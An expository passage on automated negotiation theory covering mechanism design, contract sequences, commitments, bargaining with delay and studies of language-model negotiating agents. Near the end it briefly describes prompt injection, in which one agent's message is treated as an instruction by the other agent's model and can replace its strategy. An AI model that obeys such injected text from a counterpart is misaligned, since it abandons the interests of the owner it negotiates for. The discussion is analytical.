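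The blocks domain has a similar problem, since finding a shortest plan is NP-hard even when the table has room for every block. If the goal fixes the whole arrangement, an agent can easily find a plan with at most twice the necessary moves by putting every misplaced block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. Real agents might well settle for such plans, but the theorems about honesty assume exact costs.

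### Why an imperfect planner invites lies

Suppose two postmen plan every round by always walking to the nearest address that still needs a visit. All the addresses lie on one straight road through the post office. Postman 1 has letters for places 2 units east, 3 units west and 8 units east, and postman 2 has a letter for the same place 8 units east. Under this rule, a postman with all the letters goes 2 units east, turns back to the western address, then walks to the far eastern one and back to the post office. This takes 26 units, while the shortest round takes 22.

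Postman 1 now invents a letter for a place 4 units east. After the first stop, the nearest address is the invented one, and from there the nearest is the far eastern one. The rule therefore puts the western address last and produces a 22-unit round, which is shorter than the round without the invented letter.

| Planner and declaration | Round with all the letters | Postman 1's expected walk | Postman 2's expected walk |
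|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, honest | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Simple rule, invented letter | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Exact planner, honest | 22 | 14 | 8 |

On a map without loops, inventing letters never pays if the planner is exact. Here it pays because the lie corrects the planner's mistake.

In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) found the same effect in mechanisms that use money. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) method, which generalises the second-price auction, chooses the outcome with the highest declared total value and sets payments so that each agent's interest coincides with that total. An agent then has no reason to lie, provided that the mechanism finds the best outcome. If the mechanism uses a weaker algorithm, an agent may lie to steer it towards a better outcome.

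They illustrate this with an auction that mistakenly gives the object to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the object at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but then Bob would want to bid below her. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

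Their general theorem covers problems such as choosing the cheapest set of network links for broadcasting a message, where each link's owner knows its cost. If a mechanism with VCG payments is truthful, its algorithm must be either optimal or, on some inputs, arbitrarily far from optimal. Suppose the algorithm picks a set of links that is not the cheapest, and the cost of every link outside the cheapest set then rises. If the algorithm switched to the cheapest set at any point, the owners would have had a reason to overstate their costs in the first place. A truthful mechanism must therefore keep choosing a worse set, however expensive it becomes.

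The theorem doesn't apply directly to the postmen, who use no money and whose private information is their tasks, not their costs. But Nisan and Ronen's remedy suits them. In a *second chance mechanism*, an agent declares its true information and can also suggest a different input for the algorithm to try. Postman 1 could declare only its real letters and suggest planning a route through the place 4 units east. This argument for honesty is weaker than a proof that honesty is a dominant strategy. It shows only that an agent has no known reason to lie, because it can test any promising lie openly as a suggestion.

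### Reaching the best allocation by small contracts

Agents that cannot find the best deal in one step might reach it through a series of smaller ones. Tuomas Sandholm studied this in 1998 for agents that trade tasks and can pay each other. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) restates his results for indivisible resources and gives short proofs.

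Each agent accepts only deals that leave it strictly better off after payments. Payments cancel out across the group, so every accepted deal raises the sum of utilities. Conversely, any deal that raises the sum can benefit every agent if they share the gain equally. Trading must end, because the sum keeps rising and the number of allocations is finite. It can end only at the highest sum, because from any other allocation the agents could all gain by moving directly to the best one. The agents can therefore make whatever profitable deals they find without ending at a lower sum. Without payments, they can still reach a Pareto optimal allocation, but not always the highest sum.

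The guarantee depends on allowing deals of any size. Suppose a postman has letters for two flats in the same distant building, and a colleague walks past it anyway. If the colleague takes only one letter, the first postman still has to make the trip, so the deal saves walking only if the colleague takes both. Sandholm called this a cluster contract. He also defined swaps, exchanges among several agents, and combinations of all these.

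Endriss and colleagues prove that no restricted list of contract types is always enough for agents to reach the optimum. For any deal that does not split into two deals between separate groups of agents, there are utilities and a starting allocation from which the agents cannot reach the optimum without making exactly that deal. This remains true even if every agent values each bundle of resources at either 0 or 1. Earlier versions of the theorem omitted the exception for deals that split. Transfers of a single item are always enough if each agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items.

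Searching through all possible deals soon becomes impractical. *Tractable Negotiation in Tree-structured Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, 2006) gives formulas for counting them. With three agents and nine resources, 19,682 deals are possible at every step, and only 18 of them move a single item.

Small deals have their own difficulties. Dunne, Wooldridge and Laurence (2005) analysed negotiations in which agents transfer one resource at a time. Deciding whether a chain of mutually beneficial transfers leads from one allocation to another is NP-hard, and a 2008 follow-up paper showed that it is PSPACE-complete, about as hard as classical AI planning. Even when a chain exists, it may be too long to use. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, constructed cases where its length grows exponentially with the number of resources. He also found reallocations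 that k agents can make in a single deal but that take exponentially many deals if each deal can involve at most k − 1 agents. If the limit is k − 2, no sequence of beneficial deals achieves them.

Chevaleyre and colleagues reduce the search by restricting agents' preferences. Agents may value some bundles of items more than the items separately, but any two such bundles must either be nested or share no items. The agents then consider only deals that give one whole bundle to one agent. With three agents and nine items, there are at most 51 such deals.

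These deals can still stop short of the highest total value. Suppose agent 1 values item A at 10, agent 2 values item B at 10, and agent 3, which holds both, values only the pair, at 11. Agent 3 would lose the full 11 by selling either item, and no buyer would pay more than 10. The *intrusive tree-climbing protocol* solves this by having agents ignore the value of larger bundles at first. Agent 3 then treats each item as worthless on its own, and the items go to agents 1 and 2 for a total value of 20. In later rounds the agents take larger bundles into account. Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that the protocol reaches the highest total if all the bundle values are positive.

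But a selfish agent can lose by following the protocol. If each sale splits the apparent gain equally, agent 3 receives 5 for each item, or 10 for a pair that it valued at 11. A company that foresaw this loss would not program its agent to follow the protocol. A second version adds a system agent that compensates agents for temporary losses, which brings back some of the central control that Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted to avoid.

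### Planning by selfish agents

Brafman and colleagues started from the planning problem and in 2009 introduced *planning games*, which extend the standard AI description of actions, by their preconditions and effects, to several self-interested agents. An agent may need others to make its actions possible, but each takes part only if it gains. Brafman and colleagues looked for joint plans that no agent has reason to abandon, and gave efficient algorithms for cases where the network of interactions between agents contains no cycles.

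In *Cost-Optimal Planning by Self-Interested Agents* (2013), Nissim and Brafman sought the plan with the lowest total cost and used VCG payments to give agents a reason to be honest. In one version, a central planner finds the plan. In another, the agents plan together without revealing all their private information. Optimal plans matter for honesty as well as efficiency, because an approximate planner can give agents a reason to lie again. Finding optimal plans also takes a lot of computation. In standard VCG, each agent's payment depends on how well the others could do without it, so a group of ten agents has to solve eleven planning problems optimally, one for the whole group and one with each agent left out.

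## Which assumptions carry the results, and do real agents meet them?

The theory's six standing assumptions affect its results in different ways. Lotteries between agents fail if the agents dislike risk, break their promises or cannot take over each other's work. Allowing money would mostly help, because agents could then reach agreements that the theory rules out. The theory also makes the unlisted assumption that negotiation takes no time.

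### Agents that dislike risk

Every mixed deal relies on agents caring only about their expected cost. On the ring road, the postmen would walk 6 and 4 units alone, and one postman can make all the deliveries in 7. Let p be the probability that agent 1 makes this round. The table shows which lotteries the postmen accept if a walk of x units feels as bad to them as x, x² or x³:

| How bad a walk of x units feels | Agent 1 accepts if p is at most | Agent 2 accepts if p is at least |
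|---|---|---|
| x | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| x² | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| x³ | 0.630 | 0.813 |

In the second row, the postmen can still agree, but agent 2 refuses the lottery that would divide the savings equally (p = 9/14, about 0.643). In the third row, no lottery suits them both and no pure deal achieves any of the saving, so they lose all 3 units.

A company whose agent makes thousands of small deals a day can reasonably ignore risk, since good and bad luck will roughly cancel out. It has less reason to ignore risk if the agent tosses a coin over one large contract.

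### Agents that remember

The second assumption isolates each negotiation from the others, which excludes favours and debts. Suppose two agents with conflicting goals will meet twice. At the first meeting, agent 1 would gain 10 by winning and agent 2 would gain 2. At the second, these numbers are reversed. If they toss a fair coin each time, each expects a total of 5 + 1 = 6, whereas each would get 10 if the agent with less to gain gave way at each meeting.

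But agent 2 has to give way first. At the second meeting, agent 1 can ignore the favour and insist on a coin toss, which leaves agent 2 with an expected total of only 5. Zlotkin and Rosenschein recognised that promises could transfer utility, but they set the subject aside because the agents would have to judge which promises to believe and how much debt to allow. Without a debt limit, an agent could always repay one promise by making another.

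Memory would also discourage lying. On the ring road, a postman gained only about 0.22 units on average by inventing a phantom letter. If the other postman remembered the lie and refused the next deal, the liar would lose the 1.5 units it could have saved honestly, so the designers would not need a separate fine.

But agents that remember may also have a reason to be stubborn. When two deals worth (4, 2) and (2, 4) tie, a coin toss gives each agent 3 on average. An agent with a reputation for never conceding can expect 4 from opponents that give way. If earning that reputation requires letting one negotiation fail, the agent loses 3 and recovers the loss after three more negotiations. The concession strategies are in equilibrium only if agents ignore how their behavior affects later negotiations.

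### Common units and equal abilities

The agents don't need comparable utilities to find the deal with the largest product. If agent 1 measured its savings in a unit one-tenth the size, every product would be ten times as large, and the postmen would still choose p = 9/14. But they could no longer say that they had divided the gain equally. Suppose a unit of walking costs agent 1 $2 and agent 2 $1. Each postman still saves 1.5 units, but these are worth $3 to agent 1 and $1.50 to agent 2. The designers need common units to call a deal equal, to add up the agents' utilities and to break ties by the sum.

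Symmetric abilities matter more, because a mixed deal lets the agents swap roles. Suppose agent 2 on the ring road isn't allowed to deliver to place e. Agent 1 must then always go there, which takes at least 6 units, as much as it would walk without a deal. It cannot accept any extra work, and agent 2 cannot take over the long trip in exchange, so the postmen again lose the whole saving.

Multi-plan deals, in which the agents toss a coin between two joint plans, can work even if the agents don't swap roles. They would not help here because agent 1 has to visit e under every plan. Without money, all an agent can offer in return for help is work it is able to do.

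### Keeping a promise after the toss

Multi-plan deals depend heavily on binding commitments. In the example where each agent wants a different stack reversed, the loser of the coin toss has promised to help with the winner's stack. If the loser could break that promise, the deal would be worth only 1 to each agent instead of 3.

Game theorists call a contract *self-enforcing* if no agent can do better by breaking it while the others keep it, so it needs no outside enforcement. Zlotkin and Rosenschein cite a result from Roger Myerson's textbook that a contract based on a coin toss everyone can see is self-enforcing only if the actions it assigns form a Nash equilibrium of the original game whichever way the coin lands. Letting the winner of the toss work alone meets this condition if the loser would gain nothing by interfering, but having the loser help with the winner's stack does not.

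A public coin flip would fix the concession protocol's problem with ties. If the coin decides which agent concedes when (4, 2) and (2, 4) tie, each agent expects a utility of 3 instead of the 8/3 it gets from the extended Zeuthen strategy. Neither agent has a reason to disobey the result.

Agents can sometimes do better if a mediator privately tells each of them what to do. If every agent does best by following its instruction, the result is what Robert Aumann called a *correlated equilibrium*. Suppose that in the same game, two agents who both concede would settle on a third deal worth 3.5 to each. With probability 0.6, the mediator tells both to concede. With probability 0.2 it tells only agent 1 to concede, and with probability 0.2 it tells only agent 2.

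An agent told to concede then knows that the other has the same instruction with probability 3/4. It expects 3.125 if it obeys and 3 if it stands firm. An agent told to stand firm knows that the other will concede, so it gets 4 by obeying and 3.5 by conceding. Both therefore obey, and each expects 3.3. A public coin can give them at most 3.2 each. Private instructions require a trusted mediator, however, which conflicts with the designers' wish to avoid a central decision maker.

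Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead assumed binding contracts and left self-enforcing ones to future research. Their assumption makes lotteries work, but it also makes threats believable. Suppose agent 1 wants slot 3 empty, agent 2 wants the block in that slot moved to slot 5, and each values its goal at 10. One agent can satisfy both goals with 2 operations, so they toss a fair coin to decide who does the work, and each expects a utility of 9.

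Agent 1 can do better by announcing, before the talks begin, that it will never touch the block. If public commitments are binding, agent 2 has to believe this. Agent 2's best response is then to do all the work, which gives it 8 and agent 1 the full 10. The announcement is a *passive threat* because agent 1 threatens only to withhold help, not to do damage.

Agent 2 could have made the same announcement, so whichever agent speaks first has the advantage. If both speak at once, the block stays where it is and both get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's rules exclude this contest, since the agents bargain only over deals and the world stays unchanged if they fail to agree. Designers of a real system would have to decide which commitments are binding and when agents may make them.

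### What money would change

The min condition, which requires the cheaper role in a joint plan to cost no more than the smaller of the two baselines, is needed because the agents can't use money. In an earlier example, both roles cost 4 and agents 1 and 2 had baselines of 1 and 9, so agent 1 refused. With money, agent 2 could pay agent 1 4. Agent 1 would then have a net cost of 0 and agent 2 a net cost of 8, so each would gain 1. If agents can pay each other, the sum condition alone guarantees that an acceptable deal exists.

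The assumption that agents can't pay each other is the furthest from current practice. Software agents that buy and sell for their owners routinely handle money. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mentions a payment protocol for agents that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Payments don't solve the problem of private worths, since Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem is about traders who have money.

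### When talking takes time

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that an agreement is worth the same however long it takes to reach. Kraus and Wilkenfeld dropped this assumption in *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations* (1991). In their example, two agents have to paint a wall. One has the paint and the other has the brush, so neither can do the job alone. An agent that rejects the other's proposal for dividing the work makes the next proposal. Each agent's gain is the share of the wall that the other paints, and this gain shrinks by a fixed percentage with each round of delay.

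Suppose the agent with the paint keeps 90% of its gain after each round of delay and the agent with the brush keeps 80%. Let x be the gain that the paint owner can get when it makes the offer, and y the gain that the brush owner can get when it does. Each has to offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

x = 1 − 0.8y

y = 1 − 0.9x

The solution is x = 5/7 and y = 5/14. If the paint owner starts, it offers to paint 2/7 of the wall. The brush owner accepts immediately and paints the other 5/7. If the brush owner starts, it paints slightly less, 9/14.

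The more patient agent therefore does less of the work, as does the one that makes the first offer. When both agents keep 90% of the value per round, the first paints 9/19 of the wall and the second 10/19. As the loss per round falls towards zero, the division approaches one half each, the same split the product rule would give. Kraus and Wilkenfeld suggest removing the first agent's advantage by drawing lots in every round to decide who makes the offer.

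Although the agents could negotiate forever, they agree in the first round. Their strategies are in perfect equilibrium, so neither agent would want to change its strategy partway through the negotiation. Kraus and Wilkenfeld needed this stricter test because almost any outcome of the alternating offers can be a Nash equilibrium.

They also let agents leave the negotiation. This option can change the terms, but under their conditions the agents still agree in the first round if both lose from delay. Sometimes one agent gains from delay, for example because it is using a resource that the other wants to share. If the other can leave, the two agree by the second round.

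Zlotkin later joined Kraus and Wilkenfeld in this research. When delay makes agents worse off, it changes how they divide the work, but it doesn't by itself cause them to waste time, provided they know each other's preferences.

### Lessons from British Telecom

Real agents seldom have that knowledge. Binmore and Vulkan's *Applying Game Theory to Automated Negotiation* (1997) drew on experience with ADEPT, a system of negotiating agents that British Telecom was beginning to use. For instance, preparing a quotation for a customer's network involved up to six departments, and an agent was to replace each one. The agents negotiated over price, quality and deadlines, with penalties for late work.

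Binmore and Vulkan agreed with Rosenschein and Zlotkin that Nash's bargaining solution sometimes predicts the right outcome, but thought the pair "over-optimistic" about how often it applies without modification. When agents don't know each other's valuations, costs or deadlines, bargaining usually has many equilibria. In some, each agent delays until the other gives in and reveals its position, and in others the agents never learn the truth about each other.

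Zlotkin and Rosenschein's papers allow two replies. First, they use the product rule as a target for designers, not as a prediction of what bargainers will do. Second, they publish a recommended strategy so that everybody knows which equilibrium to expect. Binmore and Vulkan partly accept the second reply, saying that for some protocols the system itself can choose an equilibrium. But a recommended strategy is useful only if it is in equilibrium. In state oriented domains, Zlotkin and Rosenschein found no mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium when goals are private, and their tolerant mechanism can be unstable when worths are private.

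Binmore and Vulkan also disagree with domain theory about how to classify encounters. Domain theory classifies them by how agents can affect each other's goals, whereas Binmore and Vulkan consider the whole structure of the game, including who moves when and who knows what. For example, a service provider may have the same tasks and costs whether it is the only one available, one of two or one of six, but these are very different strategic situations.

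Binmore and Vulkan recommend auctions when one customer faces many providers. Rosenschein and Zlotkin had used one in their example of a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers, but their classification of domains includes no criterion for switching from bargaining to an auction.

Binmore and Vulkan also warn about agents that follow rules of thumb copied from human negotiators, as ADEPT's agents did. A competitor can design a new agent to exploit such rules. For example, if a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to £100 and must buy by noon, it can wait until noon and demand £99. A fixed time limit on the negotiation creates the same opportunity, so Binmore and Vulkan suggest ending talks at a random time instead.

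This supports Zlotkin and Rosenschein's emphasis on stability and shows how much a protocol depends on the agents following it. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee instead assumed no agreed protocol. Each of their agents models the others, including how the others model it, and uses these models to choose what to do or say.

In an experimental marketplace that Guttman and Maes ran at MIT, users consistently gave false information to agents they had designed themselves because they wanted the agents to appear tougher. Binmore and Vulkan report similar problems with ADEPT. A well-designed agent already bluffs as much as is useful, so false information from its owner only misleads it.

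In the earlier example of the tolerant mechanism, where worths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with worth w does best to declare 2w/3 + 1/12. If an owner whose goal is worth 0.9 tells its agent that it is worth 0.7, the agent declares 0.55 instead of about 0.68. Its chance of reaching agreement falls from 65% to 45%, and its expected gain falls from about 0.21 to 0.19.

Even honest owners may not have thought about their preferences in enough detail to describe them. Binmore and Vulkan therefore want agents to ask their owners which results they care about, then work out themselves which actions lead to those results. A program that starts from the wrong preferences can serve its owner badly even if its strategy is perfectly consistent.

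### Do language models fit the theory?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought game theory suited programs better than people because a program's strategy is complete before play begins. This description fits programs with explicit rules but is less accurate for agents built on large language models, which receive written instructions from their owners and work out what to say as the conversation goes on. An early study of such agents, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), reported "social and irrational behaviors" when they bargained with each other.

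For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a large competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario the agents bargained over the price of a chair. In two others, between landlord and tenant and between recruiter and job candidate, they could also create value by trading concessions on different issues. As at the imagined standards meeting, the organisers set the rules and each participant controlled only one agent.

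All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The organisers chose it, with a low-randomness setting, because it followed instructions more faithfully than the alternatives in pilot tests. An owner's instructions therefore don't fully determine how an agent behaves, so the organisers had to judge each agent from a sample of negotiations. They typically needed 100 to 200 per agent to identify the same winner reliably.

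Vaccaro and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.5, to score how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often in every kind of scenario. In scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points on average, although they earned fewer than colder agents in negotiations that ended in a deal.

In domain theory, friendly wording has no effect because an offer's value depends only on its terms. In the competition, warm agents reached more deals and got less from each. This doesn't quite prove that the models respond to tone itself, because warm agents may have conceded more, which would also explain both results. Separating the two explanations would require agents that make identical offers in different words.

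A greater problem for the theory is prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains text that the other agent's model treats as an instruction. Vaccaro and colleagues list it among the effective tactics that existing negotiation theory does not explain. Game theorists assume that an opponent's message can give a player new information but cannot replace the player's strategy. If it can, an agent may abandon the recommended strategy because its opponent told it to, even when it would gain nothing by doing so.

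Bansal and colleagues found a different kind of inconsistency in a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, and exchanged messages with the businesses' agents before ordering and paying. Because the customers and businesses were synthetic, the researchers could compare each purchase with the best one available.

The strongest models came close to the best possible total benefit, but only when search worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first proposal, which gave speed an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than quality. An agent with consistent preferences would choose the same offer regardless of the order in which offers arrived.

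Better rules could reduce this bias. In the one-step protocol, agents submit their deals at the same time and a formula selects the winner, so replying faster gives no advantage. A market could similarly hold all proposals until a set time and rank them by the customer's stated criteria. Customers would then again need to state those criteria accurately, which Binmore and Vulkan's users had trouble doing.

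Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced, so the size of these effects may have changed. They also tested bargaining much more than whether agents keep promises. In the competition, an agent's job ended when it made a deal or walked away. In the simulated market, a central system handles payments and keeps the transactions in order, much like the enforcer of commitments that Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed. Such a system can make sure that a buyer pays, but to enforce a multi-plan deal, it would also have to make the loser of a coin toss work for the winner.
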